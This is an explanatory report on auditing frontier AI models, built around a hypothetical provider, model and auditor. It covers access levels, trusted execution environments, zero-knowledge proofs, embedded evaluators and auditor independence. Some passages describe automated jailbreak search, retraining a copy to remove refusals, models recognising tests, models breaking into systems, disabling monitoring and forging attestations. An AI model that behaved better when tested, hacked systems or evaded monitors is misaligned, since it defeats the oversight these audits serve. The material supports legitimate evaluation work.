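Release became the usual boundary for oversight because rules for other products attach there. A kettle can hurt few people before it leaves the factory, and its sale date is easy to establish. But a model can do valuable and risky work without ever being released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how models inside a company often have fewer safeguards and more power than the public versions. Researchers may use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Staff may be able to rewrite a model's instructions, and the model itself may be able to change company code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

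Internal models are also harder to audit at a single moment. A public product has versions and release dates, partly because customers dislike sudden changes. A company can retrain an internal model and connect it to new systems at any time, with no obvious point at which to repeat the tests. Outsiders get few hints of these changes because no customers or journalists are using the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, acknowledges that its own account is limited by this lack of information. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

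There are good reasons to treat internal use more leniently. Employees are easier to identify and discipline than anonymous customers, and the company can switch a model off at once. It also can't test a model without running it, so banning all use before an audit would be unworkable. One compromise is to require checks when a model starts doing real work for staff. But Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment from development, when a system isn't yet operational, and the Australian breaches happened during training and evaluation. A requirement that began with internal deployment might have missed them too.

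It may be better to base the checks on what a model can access than on whether it counts as deployed. A model on an isolated computer needs less outside scrutiny than one with an internet connection or permission to change the company's code. The voluntary accord between the White House and six AI companies partly reflects this approach. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, and to ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.

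### When to check again, and when a finding lapses

Brundage and colleagues propose matching how often each thing is checked to how fast it changes. Checking everything all the time would cost too much, and an annual audit would miss most of the changes at Marlow.

| Review | Best suited to | Example at Marlow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic, once or twice a year | Governance, safety culture, security practices | Calder interviews staff about how they make release decisions | Misses what happens between visits |
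| Event-triggered | Training runs, releases, major changes, incidents | Calder attacks the filter again after Marlow loosens it | Somebody has to report or notice the event |
| Continuous and automatic | Live behaviour, configuration, patterns of use | A program compares Tern's answers with July's every hour | Raises false alarms and can't judge people's decisions |

Each kind of review can catch problems that another misses. If Marlow fails to report the looser filter, the hourly comparison might reveal that Tern has changed, and Calder could then ask why. Calder would have to learn from interviews whether the product team had overruled the safety team, because continuous monitoring would not show it.

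Readers also need to know whether they can still rely on an old finding while a new review is under way. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire when their stated conditions change, through what they call live certification. A material change to the model version, the safety settings or the way customers reach the model would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation company must seek an amendment to its approval if its changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements. A simpler alternative to live certification is an expiry date.

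It is hard to decide which changes are material. Financial auditors have established thresholds, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, and AI companies change their products far more often than most regulated firms do. Calder's report would hardly ever be valid if every small edit suspended a finding, but Marlow would have a reason to call every change small if it alone decided. They could reduce the problem by agreeing on a list of material changes in July, before either knew which changes Marlow would want to make.

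Under such a list, the finding on the hacking filter would lapse in October. The finding on biological weapons would need at least a partial retest, because Tern can now search the web and a smaller model answers some of the questions. Calder's conclusions about how Marlow makes decisions could still hold after all of October's changes, as long as Marlow followed its own procedure for approving them.

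## How can auditors see enough without exposing trade secrets?

Calder can replay an incident, sample real conversations or repeat a test on Tern only if Marlow shows it material that hardly anyone else has seen. Marlow has good reasons to hesitate. Calder may audit Marlow's rival Petrel a few months later, and thieves who can't break into Marlow's network may be able to break into Calder's.

### What is secret, and why

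Tern's weights are Marlow's most valuable secret, because anyone who copies them has the model. Marlow also protects its training methods and data, which would help Petrel build a similar model. It keeps the details of its safeguards secret because they would help attackers get around them. Marlow's logs contain customers' conversations, and most of the secrets in them belong to the customers.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and an EU directive, both from 2016, define a trade secret in much the same way, as information that isn't generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to protect it. Marlow doesn't have to register anything, and the protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. But Petrel breaks no law if it discovers the same training method through its own research.

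Marlow can be audited without losing this protection. The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose a trade secret by disclosing it to people with no duty to keep it confidential. Calder takes on that duty if it signs a confidentiality agreement before it sees anything. Marlow still can't prevent every disclosure. The American statute protects people who report a suspected crime or other violation in confidence to the government or a lawyer, and the EU directive has an exception for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

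Commercial secrets and security secrets need different protection. A leaked training method mainly hurts Marlow. The loss is financial, a court can award damages, and the method may be obsolete within a year. A leaked way around the biological weapons filter could hurt people outside the company, and damages would not undo that harm. For the training method and the weights, Marlow needs an auditor with no ties to its competitors. It also needs to show the weights and the details of the filter to as few people as possible, however trustworthy they are.

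Providers often have both safety and commercial reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of its research speed, it said the material could help other developers move faster. People who fear a race to build more powerful AI could accept that as a safety reason, but a company trying to protect its lead would say the same thing. Other facts are only embarrassing. If Marlow described the researcher's dissent in Tern's release file in general terms, for example, the description would help neither Petrel nor an attacker.

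### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how access limits an audit. With black-box access, an auditor sends prompts and reads the answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some of the model's intermediate results, such as the probabilities it gave to other words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights and run calculations on them. The paper also argues for access to information outside the model, including training data, documents and the provider's own test results.

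| Access | What Calder could do with Tern | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Attack the filter as a customer would | Abilities that Tern's refusals hide |
| Grey-box | Read Tern's unedited reasoning; see how close it came to answering | Anything Tern works out without writing it down |
| White-box | Search for attacks automatically; retrain a copy; look for signs that Tern recognises tests | How Marlow trained Tern and how its staff use it |
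| Records and interviews | Compare Marlow's conduct with its promises | Anything that nobody recorded or will talk about |

White-box access lets testers search for attacks much more systematically. A tester with black-box access has to guess which wording might work and learns little from a refusal. With the weights, a program can calculate which change to the prompt would most increase the probability that Tern starts to comply, make that change and repeat this thousands of times. If the program still fails, that is better evidence of a strong safeguard than a few hundred failed guesses, although someone may later invent a better search method.

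An auditor can also retrain a copy of the model. If Tern refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, it may or may not know how. Calder could train a copy for a few hours on examples of compliance and ask again. A useful answer would show that Tern had the ability despite refusing. This matters because anyone who stole the weights could do the same retraining.

White-box access might also help auditors test models that recognise tests. Calder could record Tern's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, during obvious tests and during real work. It could then look for a pattern that appears only in the tests, suppress it and test Tern again. If Tern behaves worse, the original result was too favourable. But researchers are still developing these methods, and the pattern might represent something else, so Calder couldn't conclude much from finding no difference.

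Marlow can do all of this without giving Calder a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a provider can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their programs there. Nobody could then steal the weights from the auditor, but Marlow's engineers would have to build the connection, and Marlow could watch what Calder was doing.

Grey-box access is already fairly common, mostly as access to a model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research this access for evaluations since GPT-5. METR also had access to the unedited reasoning of the most capable internal models when it studied AI agents inside four companies. Companies tend to hide this reasoning from customers, partly because a competitor could train a model to imitate it.

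The industry's main reservation is about sharing what auditors need to repeat a company's test exactly. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that exact repetition may not be feasible when a test depends on confidential techniques or on infrastructure that the company can't share securely. An assessor can review the test's design instead, but the forum acknowledges that this won't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

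Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even deep access is inadequate if it covers only a model's final snapshot. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face much earlier in their development, so no test of the finished model could have prevented the break-in. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but METR's experience supports it. METR used Anthropic's records and unpublished examples to discover the miscounted survey answer and the weakness of the company's monitoring, which access to Claude's weights would not have revealed.

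OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and that those for GPT-5 covered scheming, laboratory planning and hacking, among other subjects. These tests took place before deployment to customers, but a company's staff can start using a model long before then.

### Contracts, reading rooms and split teams

The simplest protection is a confidentiality contract, which takes little time or money and which other industries rely on. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. But a contract mostly helps after a secret has leaked. If one of Calder's staff tells Petrel about Marlow's training method, Marlow can sue, but Petrel's engineers will still know the method.

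A contract can also protect the provider from criticism. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report only for confidential material. METR (2026) did not change its conclusions or tone because of that review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Calder could avoid this problem by agreeing with Marlow in advance on a list of confidential subjects and keeping its conclusions off the list. Brundage and colleagues note that the terms of these contracts are rarely public, so few outsiders could check that Calder had done this.

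For more sensitive material, Marlow could set up a reading room. American courts often order something similar in patent cases, where one side's experts read the other side's source code on a computer with no internet connection and may print only a limited number of pages. Calder's staff would read Tern's training records at Marlow's office, without their phones, and take away only notes that Marlow had checked. This makes copying much harder, but it also slows the audit. Calder can't use its own software or ask an absent colleague for help, and Marlow can learn from the notes what Calder suspects.

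Britain has tried this approach with Huawei, a Chinese supplier of telephone equipment. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre in Banbury examined the company's source code. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff couldn't confirm that the code they had examined was the code running in British networks. Calder could likewise read everything about Tern in the reading room and still not know whether customers were using that model.

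Marlow can also limit how many people see a secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team examine certain material on site under a stricter agreement. Two of Calder's ten auditors might see the training method, promise not to work for a competitor for a year, and tell their colleagues only whether it supports Marlow's claims. The other eight can't check that judgement, though, and one of them might have recognised a problem the two missed. The arrangement works best if Calder, not Marlow, chooses the two.

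Whatever the contract says, Marlow has to judge whether Calder can protect confidential information. METR published an outline of its security precautions in February 2026, a month before attackers stole one of its access keys. A provider can reasonably ask an auditor for a similar outline and for evidence that the precautions work. But a small nonprofit may struggle to afford the security that a provider wants, so strict requirements could limit auditing to a few large firms.

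Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share. Suppose Calder wants to know how many documents in Tern's training data explain how to make nerve agents. A model on Marlow's servers could read the data and report the number without showing anyone at Calder the documents. It could read far more text than any person, but it might overlook some documents, and Marlow could give it incomplete data. Calder could choose the model, write its prompt and plant a few known documents to see whether it finds them. One auditor with special permission could then compare a random sample of its answers with the originals.

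### What readers lose to redaction

The public usually can't see everything an auditor sees. The company's board gets the full report, and Brundage and colleagues propose sometimes giving it to regulators too. This lets people with authority act on details that would be dangerous to publish. But a board can ignore those details without anyone outside knowing, and each additional recipient could leak the report, although the EU's authorities have confidentiality duties.

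The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show how much a redaction can matter. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

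"Less than two" was literally consistent with all this, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could have used that wording without revealing any training method or exact figure. However, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

An auditor can at least tell readers how redaction affects the conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discloses that the reviewers read five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, along with a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers also try to mark each conclusion that relies on non-public evidence. METR's report on four companies says more generally, near the beginning, that except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important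 to its conclusions.

Calder's statement that a redaction was harmless is useful only if Calder is also free to say that a redaction was misleading. Otherwise, readers learn nothing from its silence. The contract should therefore let Calder describe the effect of a redaction without describing the secret, for example by writing that the missing evidence made it less confident about the filter.

### Private tests on private weights

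Contracts and redaction require people to trust each other, but several technical methods reduce the trust needed. One is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted in memory and is designed so that even the computer's administrator can't read them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed using it for audits in *Attestable Audits* (2025). It suits a common stalemate, where Marlow won't hand over its weights and Calder won't hand over its test questions because Marlow could train Tern on them.

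Such an audit of Tern would have five steps:

1. Marlow and Calder agree on the program that will run the test. Both read its code, so Marlow can see that it won't leak the weights and Calder can see that it won't leak the questions.
2. A server loads the program into the sealed environment. The processor calculates a hash of the program, a short string of characters that would be different if anyone had changed the code.
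3. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. This is the attestation. It lets Marlow and Calder confirm, from anywhere, that the agreed program is running in a real sealed environment.
4. Marlow sends the encrypted weights and Calder sends the encrypted questions. Only the sealed program can decrypt them.
5. The program puts the questions to Tern, marks the answers and releases only the score. It also releases a signed record with hashes of the weights, the questions and the program, so that a third party can later check which model took which test.

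Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and used it to run standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. The environment doesn't have to slow a model much. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured an overhead below 7% for most typical requests on Nvidia's H100 chips, and almost none for the largest model it tested, which had 70 billion parameters, or weights. The most capable models are much larger and run across many chips that must exchange data securely, so the overhead for Tern could be higher.

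Security is the main weakness. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment. They connected a device between an Intel server's processor and its memory and recovered the key that the server uses to sign attestations. Anyone with that key can forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, and in an audit the party with the strongest reason to cheat may have that access because it owns the building. Marlow and Calder could use a neutral data centre instead, but Marlow would then have to let its encrypted weights leave its premises.

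The method works well for a fixed list of questions that a program can mark, but less well for testing by expert attackers. They need to see each answer before they decide what to try next, so the program would have to show them Tern's answers, including any dangerous ones. A sealed environment also can't help with an interview.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Two cryptographic tools can link an audited model to the one customers use. In the first, a commitment, Marlow calculates a short string from Tern's weights and a secret random number, and gives it to Calder in July. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but Marlow can't later find a different set of weights that matches it. Calder can also commit to its questions and pass marks before the audit and reveal them afterwards, so Marlow can check that Calder didn't change them once it saw the results.

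A commitment alone doesn't show which model is answering customers, since Marlow could commit to Tern and serve a cheaper model. Marlow also needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it.

A model computes its answer through a very long series of additions and multiplications, which can be written as equations linking the prompt, the weights and the answer. When Tern answers a prompt, Marlow's software records the intermediate results and combines the equations into far fewer checks that depend on random numbers. If even one step were wrong, or Marlow had used different weights, the checks would almost certainly fail. Calder sees the outcome of the checks and the July commitment, but never the weights.

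Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a particular response came from it. Anthropic's researchers built it with collaborators from several institutions, including EPFL and MIT. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), they tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

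| Step | Measured cost for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Extra computing | About 72 times that of normal use, and 94 times under the heaviest load |

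This overhead is manageable for a small audit. If each of Calder's 300 biological weapons attempts took 1,024 tokens, a single chip could prove all the answers in about 47 minutes, and Calder could check them in about an hour and a half. A hacking test with a budget of 100 million tokens would take the same chip more than ten days to prove, even if long requests were no slower to prove than short ones.

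Marlow couldn't prove to its customers that every answer came from Tern, because that would take more than 70 times its present computing power. It could instead keep the records needed for a proof and let Calder pick random answers to check afterwards. If Marlow had secretly used a different model for 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests. Marlow wouldn't know in advance which answers Calder would pick, so it couldn't use Tern only for those.

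FlashProve is still a prototype. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol is sound. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand. FlashProve's proofs also cover only the model's calculation. If Marlow loosened the filter around Tern, every proof would still pass unless the filter were part of that calculation.

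An auditor could extend the method from single answers to a whole test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a provider prove its model's score on a public set of questions while keeping the weights secret. Marlow could then publish a score that anyone can check. But public questions might end up in Tern's training data, and if Calder used private questions instead, Marlow would still see them when it ran the model. A sealed environment is better for secret questions, but it requires trusting the chip's maker, which a zero-knowledge proof does not.

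Neither method can make a bad test informative. Calder could prove beyond reasonable doubt that Tern scored 98% on questions that were too easy, or that it refused every request in a test it had recognised as a test. Someone still has to read the questions and decide whether the score means anything, which requires access to people and records as well as the model.

### Outsiders working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

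Assessors embedded in a company work on its premises and computers, so little sensitive material has to leave, and they can ask an engineer what a puzzling record means. Two AI companies began such arrangements in late 2026, after arguments about secrecy. On 13 October, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets (*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

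Two days later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), summarises the terms from Anthropic's blog post. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

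Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with several more organisations.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each agreement has its own subject and terms.

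| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Redactions in agreed categories; no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, snapshots, training data and records, monitoring systems, researchers | Redactions of confidential information; special rule for conversations with employees |
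| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one very large training run | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Redactions of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |
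| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Internal workings of models in training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in what assessors can see by default. METR can usually see a document at Anthropic unless there is a reason to withhold it, while an assessor at OpenAI generally has to ask. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff can request more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. That would expose an unreasonable refusal, but Transluce can't ask for records it doesn't know exist.

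Interviews are one of the main benefits of working inside a company, but OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish from them. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the logs. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a mistaken recollection as fact. It also means that OpenAI will often learn what employees have been saying, and in a small team it might guess who said it. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

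Transluce can study at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models but can't publish the results, even though models often have the most freedom and the fewest safeguards inside the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will get the complete findings. If Transluce finds a serious problem with an internal model, the public will have to rely on the committee to act.

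OpenAI's terms include safeguards for the assessors. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the company can't demand a redaction from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

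Delay is harder to judge than redaction. If Apollo finds a way to switch off OpenAI's monitoring, it should wait until OpenAI has fixed the problem before publishing the details. Security researchers often do this, and many set a deadline of about 90 days so that the company can't delay publication indefinitely. But 90 days might be too long for an AI model, since the company could have replaced the model by then. An assessor could instead publish its overall conclusion at once and hold back only the details that an attacker could use.

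NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge, but welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced the company to start it. That assessment seems fair for a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

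Anthropic's arrangement is stronger as written, but its redaction categories leave room for disagreement. "Information about model architecture" could cover a few technical details or much of the evidence on why a model behaves as it does. The main protection against a broad reading is METR's right to criticise a redaction, which works only if METR is willing to use it against a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

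## What makes an auditor independent and competent?

Marlow chose Calder, pays its fees and will decide whether to hire it for the next audit. Calder's staff know this when they decide how prominently to report an ambiguous result, even if nobody at Marlow mentions it. Other AI companies are potential clients too, and an audit firm known for delaying launches may struggle to win their business.

Honest individuals can't solve this on their own, because lenient firms can take the clients that strict firms lose. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Securities backed by risky mortgages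 therefore carried top ratings, which investors trusted until the housing market collapsed.

A contract can at least stop the fee from depending on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has proposed minimum conditions for independent work. They cover pay that depends on results, access to models and when evaluators should step aside, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). But Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor with a fixed fee may still expect future work to depend on favourable findings. Even an evaluator that charges nothing has this problem if it needs the company's permission to examine the next model.

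### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence that a different arrangement can make auditors more truthful comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution on three visits a year and reports to the regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the other rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

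Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to have these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
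- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

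To check the auditors' reports under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants still using it. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

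Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Fifteen firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and they reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the measurable improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under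 the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but this comparison was not part of the randomised design. The researchers also expected the changes to depend on each other. Auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants can still choose them, whoever pays the fee, and a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings.

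### What the trial means for AI

The most useful result for AI is that the same firms behaved differently under different rules. Who assigns the auditor, who pays and who checks the work can therefore matter more than the auditor's character. Finding honest auditors is not enough, and neither is certifying them, which Gujarat had done all along.

Back-checks could work for some AI audits. For example, a second firm could rerun a random sample of Calder's hacking tests. Calder's opinion on whether Tern might escape human control would be much harder to check because, unlike pollution, loss of control has no unit, legal limit or standard instrument. Tying Calder's pay to accuracy would also give the firm a reason to focus on questions with checkable answers, which may not be the most important ones.

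Random assignment is harder with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all doing much the same work. An AI regulator might find only two or three organisations able to assess biological risks, and one of them might already work for the company's main competitor.

Penalties also matter. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants, so a truthful report could have serious consequences for a plant. An honest report on an AI model will have less effect if nobody can act on it. The trial also mainly addressed auditors who could have reported the truth and chose not to. AI auditors might be honest and still miss a danger because they don't know how to measure it.

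### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and exaggerating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could therefore have lost more than its audit fee by objecting to the accounts, and because of its consulting, it was auditing work it had helped to design.

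Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which prohibits auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. Public companies and securities brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

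The law left the basic conflict in place, because each company still picks and pays its auditor, though a committee of its directors must now do this instead of its executives. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. The oversight board's inspectors have continued to find poor work. In 2023 they found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected. The public knows about these failures only because the board inspects auditors. The 46% figure overstates the problem in ordinary audits, because the inspectors choose many cases that look risky.

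### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. European law required a notified body to assess PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. Its auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved silicone before each visit. The auditors never examined PIP's business records or had its implants tested. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. By then, about 300,000 women around the world had received PIP's implants.

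TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. A patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act if they saw signs that a device might break the rules. A French appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. EU rules now require notified bodies to visit each maker of such devices unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

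PIP's paperwork described a sound manufacturing process, so an auditor who compared the paperwork with the standard would have found little wrong. Paying TÜV Rheinland differently might have made it more suspicious, but it also needed the authority to look at things PIP didn't expect it to see, and the habit of doing so. For Calder, this could mean testing Tern's filter through an ordinary customer's account without telling Marlow, or comparing Marlow's list of models with its records of chip use.

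### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires employers to get a yearly independent audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. Under the city's rules, an auditor isn't independent if, for example, they helped to develop or use the tool or have a financial interest in its vendor.

However, the law applies to very few tools. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters glance at a CV before accepting the tool's ranking may decide that it needs no audit. The audit covers differences by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age or disability.

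*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. An outsider can't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because they may not use such tools or may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. The Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. A law on foundation models could likewise achieve little, even with excellent rules on auditors' independence, if companies decided which models needed an audit.

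### Who evaluates AI models, and who pays?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166 came from outside organisations. The same few outside evaluators appear in different companies' system cards, and some receive money from companies whose models they help evaluate. The rest of the funding comes largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

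These figures cover only what companies, evaluators and funders disclose. They also don't measure how much each evaluation contributed, since a month of expert attacks and a quick automated test each count as one. Companies would run most of the tests under almost any arrangement, because they test their models throughout development. Outside evaluators' financial dependence is more worrying. If a company and two or three foundations pay for most outside work, an evaluator that offends one of them may have few other sources of funding.

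Philanthropic funding makes auditors less dependent on AI companies but can create other conflicts of interest. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay by Anton Leicht from around late 2024, argues that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy organisations that campaign for more evaluations. Opponents of regulation can then portray the campaign as an effort to create work for the evaluators. Leicht gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, who was involved both in drafting a Californian AI safety bill and in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht says the conflict was eventually resolved but had probably already reduced political support for the bill.

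Leicht also thinks evaluators have an incentive to produce dramatic results. A finding that a model can scheme against its users attracts much more attention from journalists and donors than a careful estimate of how often it does so. The developer may not mind, because alarming results also publicize its model's capabilities. This bias is the opposite of the one in Gujarat, where auditors kept their clients by finding nothing wrong.

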